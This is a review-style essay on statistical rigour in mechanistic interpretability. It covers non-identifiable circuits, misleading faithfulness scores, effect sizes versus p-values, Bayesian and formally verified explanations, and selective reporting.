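Non-identifiability can arise in a network with only two internal units, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a circuit, we set any unit outside it to zero:

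| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. More data can't help, because there are only two possible inputs and we have tried both. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are the same size and play identical roles. Interventions do separate the three circuits. If we set A to 1 when *X* is 0, the network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units.

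In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two very different circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2. They trained a search to find one circuit, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each ranked the right name above the other every time, even with all edges outside the circuit set to zero.

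This doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first one, over 90% of the second circuit's edges remained, but the network gave the right name the higher probability only 46% of the time. The second circuit must therefore depend on the edges it shares with the first, or work only when much of the rest of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the search may have created a mechanism that GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

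In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested smaller groups exhaustively. Three language models answered two-step questions. In one, about *The Lion King*, the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

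The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been more confident (4 of 13). Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, because the confidence cutoff came from looking at one model's results.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

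In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could count the explanations that pass. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They counted explanations in two ways.

They first tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

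They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could be carrying out their steps. They tested each match using interchange intervention accuracy, which involves copying an internal value from one run of the network into another, making the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checking whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. Both algorithms reached 100%, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to neurons.

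Some of these explanations differ only trivially, since a circuit with one unnecessary edge counts separately from the same circuit without it. But the two algorithms propose different intermediate steps, and the test could not distinguish between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

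### Matching an algorithm to a random network

Interchange interventions become even less informative if researchers can use any function to map a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. They often assume that each step corresponds to a direction in the activations, and use a linear map to find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves that task.

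The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer can produce every output. It also assumes that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The activations then identify the input, so an unrestricted map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It computes what the algorithm would do and maps this to activations that produce the same output.

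The experiments included networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a flexible enough map, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for IOI to Pythia models with random weights and reached 100% interchange accuracy on test examples. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the trained model. Repeating the analysis on random networks would reveal this problem, because the trained network could not beat their perfect score.

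The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. A map that keeps working on very different inputs would therefore be better evidence, but researchers haven't agreed on how complex the map may be.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

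| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or the researcher hasn't corrected for multiple tests | A new set of prompts gives a different circuit |
| Misspecification | Even the best permitted explanation fits badly | A researcher looks for a ten-edge circuit, but the behaviour needs thousands of edges |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Unit A alone and unit B alone both match the network |
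| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can read tense from a layer, and the researcher claims that the network uses it |

More data reduces only estimation error. Non-identifiability can look like estimation error because small changes in the data or settings can determine which of two equally well-fitting circuits a search returns.

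### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A faithfulness score may be the wrong measurement for choosing a circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. It scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, and also measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score agrees with the full model less often on the new prompts.

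Among circuits found by four automated methods, the score misranked 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. To check whether the search methods caused these errors, Geng and colleagues also randomly edited circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. When they replaced values outside the circuit with values from other prompts, the score misranked 4–8% of pairs, and the better-scoring circuit in those pairs agreed with the model 1–4 percentage points less often than the other, on average. When they replaced the values with zeros on the greater-than task, the score misranked 53% of pairs, and the average gap was 26 points.

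Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacement values, which give the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. A circuit can then score well because it handles these unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original values reversed 96 of 100 misrankings, but the researchers had selected these cases, so 96% is not a general success rate.

Their measure of agreement has a similar weakness because it also replaces everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts. The 53% figure therefore shows that the two interventions rank circuits differently, but not that either one correctly identifies the mechanism. Some misrankings are also unsurprising, since a small change in probabilities can change an answer while a larger one leaves it the same. The results still matter to anyone who uses such a score to choose between circuits, because a better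 search for circuits would not correct how the score ranks them.

### Can researchers narrow the choice?

Richer interventions are the most promising remedy when a network is redundant. If at least one permitted explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that pass. We knew which interventions to add in the two-unit network, but nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the candidate explanations in a large network.

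Changing the kind of intervention can also correct a mistaken interpretation. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model whose removal reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about a particular capital.

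Simplicity is a less reliable guide. In the two-unit network, preferring the simplest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, and it rules out the circuit with both units, which is the only one that survives the interventions. Restricting the permitted explanations works better when the method is too flexible, as with the unrestricted maps. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored in other ways.

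*The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers who can't single out one explanation report every explanation that passes their tests. For the two-unit network tested only on ordinary inputs, the report would be "either unit is enough". That report is accurate and short, but a list of 45,500 interpretations would be too long to be useful, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large model.

Summarising the list by keeping only its most common parts can also fail. Suppose a search returns unit A in half its runs and unit B in the other half. Neither appears in a majority of runs, so the method of Anani and colleagues would abstain on both and leave an empty circuit, even though either unit alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

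Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants useful predictions may not need a unique explanation. Either one-unit circuit correctly predicts the two-unit network's output on ordinary inputs. But if an engineer believed that A was the whole mechanism and removed it to stop the behaviour, the behaviour would not change.

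A realist would reply that the network still carries out one particular algorithm, whether or not our tests can find it. The two-unit network supports this view, since it has two redundant pathways and each one-unit circuit leaves one out. *The Dead Salmons* accepts that realism may be right, but argues that a realist who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others. A perfect score does not rule out an incompatible algorithm that can get the same score.

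## When is an estimate or a proof better than a significance test?

A researcher can make almost any effect statistically significant by running a network on enough prompts. Ecologists who work with computer simulations have the same problem. White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that these researchers should stop testing for differences between simulations and measure how large the differences are.

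### More runs make any effect significant

Suppose that removing an attention head turns 1.1% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 1.0% from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that removing the head does not change accuracy. If the observed drop equals the true one, larger samples give these results:

| Prompts | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the drop (percentage points) |
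|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | −0.80 to 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | −0.18 to 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.07 to 0.13 |

As the number of prompts grows, the p-value shrinks while the interval narrows around a tiny effect. With 10,000 prompts, the result is far from significant, but the interval already rules out a drop of half a point.

White and colleagues give a real example, a simulation of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. The simulation's results differed between three versions of the lobsters' feeding behaviour, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. The ecologists who ran the simulation ignored the p-value and concluded from plots that the choice of version had little effect.

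White and colleagues also object that the null hypothesis is false from the start, because the programmer knows she changed the model. Nobody writes a trained network's weights by hand, but the null hypothesis of exactly no effect is usually false in a dense network too. One exception is a feature that the model never receives. Runs can also take a lot of compute, as when a researcher has to train an SAE on each of 20 random networks.

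The remedy is to decide beforehand how large an effect must be to matter. If only a drop of more than 1 point matters, the researcher can test the null hypothesis "the drop is at most 1 point". With more prompts, she is then less likely to reject the null for the head above, and more likely to reject it for a head whose removal causes a 3-point drop. Conversely, a large effect can have an unimpressive p-value when the sample is small, as Wasserstein and Lazar warn in *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016).

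Maleki and colleagues suggest measuring a circuit's effect size by the "variance explained", like R² in regression. One version would be

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between circuit and model) / (variance of the model's output).

An effect size also depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. If the model's output has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts and the circuit is typically off by 1, R² is 0.75. On more varied prompts, with a standard deviation of 4, the same errors would give an R² of 0.94.

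### Explanations as descriptive statistics

Before estimating or testing a quantity, we need to know what it means. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat an explanation as a summary statistic of a function, one that reduces a complicated model to a few numbers, as an average reduces a list of incomes to a single number. They say that a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive idea precise and its connection to that idea is clear.

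The nearest input that would receive a different decision has an interpretation because it shows what would have to change. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important, but different methods give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can solve this. Nobody would choose between the mean and the median by scoring them on a collection of datasets, because they measure different things.

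They advise using a statistic that directly measures the property of interest. A regulator who wants to know whether refusal rates differ between districts should compare the refusal rates, not the attribution scores for postcode.

Sometimes a descriptive statistic doesn't need a test. If the bank has 10,000 past applicants and there are 400 postcodes, the regulator can run all 4 million combinations and find the exact share that change the decision. There is no sampling error, so a p-value would add nothing. The figure becomes uncertain only when she applies it to other people, such as next year's applicants.

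*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this view for questions about a network's ordinary behaviour, but objects that many interpretability claims are about interventions. A summary of ordinary activations can't establish that a component carries out a certain step. However, the average effect of removing the component is also a summary statistic, and its meaning is clear. It doesn't show which step the component carries out, so that claim still needs a more specific test.

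### Degrees of belief

Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a hypothesis is true. It needs a prior, a distribution that describes the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. The data turn the prior into a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the prior and the model of the data are right.

In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP. These give the same scores as the originals, which are the coefficients of a linear model, but add a credible interval around each. For one person in a criminal-justice dataset, LIME's scores from 100 altered copies of the input contradicted its scores from 2,000. The Bayesian version's intervals from 100 copies overlapped, which showed that 100 were too few to tell which feature mattered most.

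The method can also estimate how many copies are needed. If each feature is kept or removed with equal probability and all copies count equally, the number is about

4s² × (1.96/h)²,

where s² is the average squared error of the linear model and *h* is the half-width of the 95% interval. (Slack and colleagues call *h* the width, but their formula treats it as half the width.) With an *s* of 0.2 and an *h* of 0.05, this gives 246 copies. Halving *h* would require four times as many.

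A linear model can have narrow intervals around its coefficients and still be a poor explanation. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. The output depends entirely on these features, but a linear model with a constant term gives both a coefficient of zero, and more copies only narrow the intervals around zero. Slack and colleagues therefore also report the uncertainty in the linear model's error. In this example, the error would have a standard deviation of 0.5 however many copies were used, which would clearly show that the linear model fits badly.

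*The Dead Salmons* proposes a similar analysis for whole explanations. In the network where units A and B do the same job, a researcher who prefers small circuits might initially assign 45% probability to the circuit with only A, 45% to the circuit with only B and 10% to the circuit with both. All three fit the ordinary inputs perfectly, so these inputs don't change the probabilities. Setting A to 1 on an input of 0 rules out the circuit with only B, which raises the probability of only A to 82% and of both to 18%. Setting B to 1 then rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both units.

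The posterior shows the ambiguity, but until she runs the interventions, her 90% belief in a one-unit circuit comes entirely from the prior. In a large model, she also can't list every possible circuit. If the right one isn't on her list, she may end up believing in the least bad circuit that is.

### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Proof can replace sampling for some claims. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes mathematical claims about a model, which we can check analytically, from claims that need an experiment and claims about what people can predict, which need a user study. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, proves mathematical claims about circuits.

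The guarantee covers every input in a region, such as all images made by changing each pixel of a given image by at most 0.01. When the components outside the circuit are set to zero, the circuit's output for each of these images must be within a tolerance δ of the full network's output. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network that feeds both the same image. They use a program called a verifier to calculate an upper limit on how far apart the two outputs can be for any image in the region. If that limit is at most δ, the guarantee holds for the whole region.

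To find a circuit, they start with the full network and try to remove one component at a time. They make the removal permanent only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still meets the guarantee. They compared this with a faster search that checked only the original images, three for each circuit:

| Task | Components in network | Average circuit size, fast search | Fast circuits faithful across the region | Average circuit size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
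|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The fast search took less than a second on average. All the proven circuits were faithful across the region, because the search required it.

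The comparison shows that agreement on three images doesn't guarantee agreement on similar ones, but we can learn little from it about larger samples. If the circuit didn't fail on any of 300 random images from the region, a researcher could conclude, as in the postcode test, that it fails on less than 1% of the region. Unlike the proof, this test could miss a small part of the region where the circuit fails.

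The guarantee is also narrower than the word "faithful" suggests. For digits, it ensures only that the circuit's raw score for the correct digit is within 2 of the network's. The scores for other digits can differ by any amount, so the circuit could predict a different digit from the network and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only small variations of three images. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average proven circuit needed about 29 of the 31 neurons, so it was hardly simpler than the full network.

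A second version of the guarantee covers a range of replacement values for the components outside the circuit, instead of only zero. When both guarantees hold over suitable regions, adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The search then ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. Testing components one at a time can't normally establish this, because two components might cancel each other out, so that removing either one alone would break the circuit but removing both would not. The proof relies on the strong assumption that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also occur on a single input.

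Proofs are still far from practical for language models. The largest of the four networks has about 270,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, and Pythia-70M, a small language model, has about 250 times as many. Exact verification is NP-hard, and Hadad and colleagues stopped some checks after 45 seconds without an answer.

### Selective reporting misleads with any statistic

Replacing p-values with estimates doesn't prevent double dipping. If a researcher measures 20 attention heads that have no effect on a behaviour and reports only the largest estimate, that estimate will be 1.9 standard errors above zero on average.

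Mayo, in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, argues that Bayesian methods don't guard against this either. A Bayesian could reply that a good prior does. If the heads' true effects are centred on zero and vary as much as the measurement noise, the posterior estimate is half the measured effect. That estimate is right on average, even for a head she picked because it scored highest. This works only if the prior matches the real distribution of effects. With a flat prior, the credible interval is the same as the confidence interval and misleads just as often.

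The same dispute arises when a researcher keeps collecting data until the result is significant. Many Bayesians hold that her reason for stopping doesn't change what the data show. Mayo replies that it matters how easily the researcher's method would have produced the same result if the claim were false. Confidence sequences meet this objection and also provide an estimate.

In an example from Mayo that is close to the bank's case, a company that searches through enough factors can find a correlation to justify almost any decision about a person, even if the real reason was race. Mayo's general rule is that a claim is unwarranted if nobody has seriously tried to find its flaws. Police may still search a whole DNA database for a match, because they know that someone left the sample and their method rarely matches the wrong person.

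*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes a way to make selective reporting visible when a company submits a claim about a circuit to a regulator. The company lists every defensible way to do the analysis, runs them all and reports the largest share of them that support the same claim. The regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. A planned replication on Pythia-160M has 924 combinations of analysis choices, which shows how much freedom a researcher has if she reports only one.

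### Does exploratory work need a test?

*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because such work is meant to find hypotheses, not to test them. This seems right, since a researcher who had to correct for every neuron she looked at would either stop exploring or stop recording how many she had examined.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat even the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis. They use an example from neuroscience to show why a first finding needs further tests. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts the bird's song, which suggests that the region is necessary for singing. But after permanent damage to the region, the bird recovers its song. The brief silencing disrupted the song because it suddenly disturbed other regions that receive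 signals from the silenced one.

The same caution applies to networks trained on scientific data, which may predict the data by a different mechanism from the one that produced them. Hu and colleagues therefore regard a mechanism found in the network as a hypothesis about the world that needs evidence from new experiments or measurements.

Researchers can misuse the exemption by presenting exploratory findings as established. Barez and colleagues report that papers in the field often show results on carefully selected examples or on tasks where the method works well. A researcher can avoid this by searching one set of prompts freely, writing down a specific prediction, and testing it on another set.

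### Interpretability as a form of evaluation

A benchmark can show that a model gives the right answers, but not whether it would still do so if a misleading pattern in its training data disappeared. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could fill this gap if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine word. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a certain neuron causes the model to choose the masculine word. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or to men, which would not. Both readings fit the training data perfectly, but they predict different responses to a sentence that mentions a male nurse.

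Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method against their three standards. One kind is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts chosen by experts and then bases its answer on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

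These ratings are judgements about whole methods, but claims made with the same method can differ greatly in how easy they are to test. For example, "the model attends to this word, so the word matters" is too vague to test, but "removing this attention head will make the model choose the wrong name" is easy to test.

A claim that meets all three standards still needs an error rate. Correctly predicting the gender in 6 of 10 new translations is weak support for one reading of the neuron, because random guessing would do at least as well 38% of the time.
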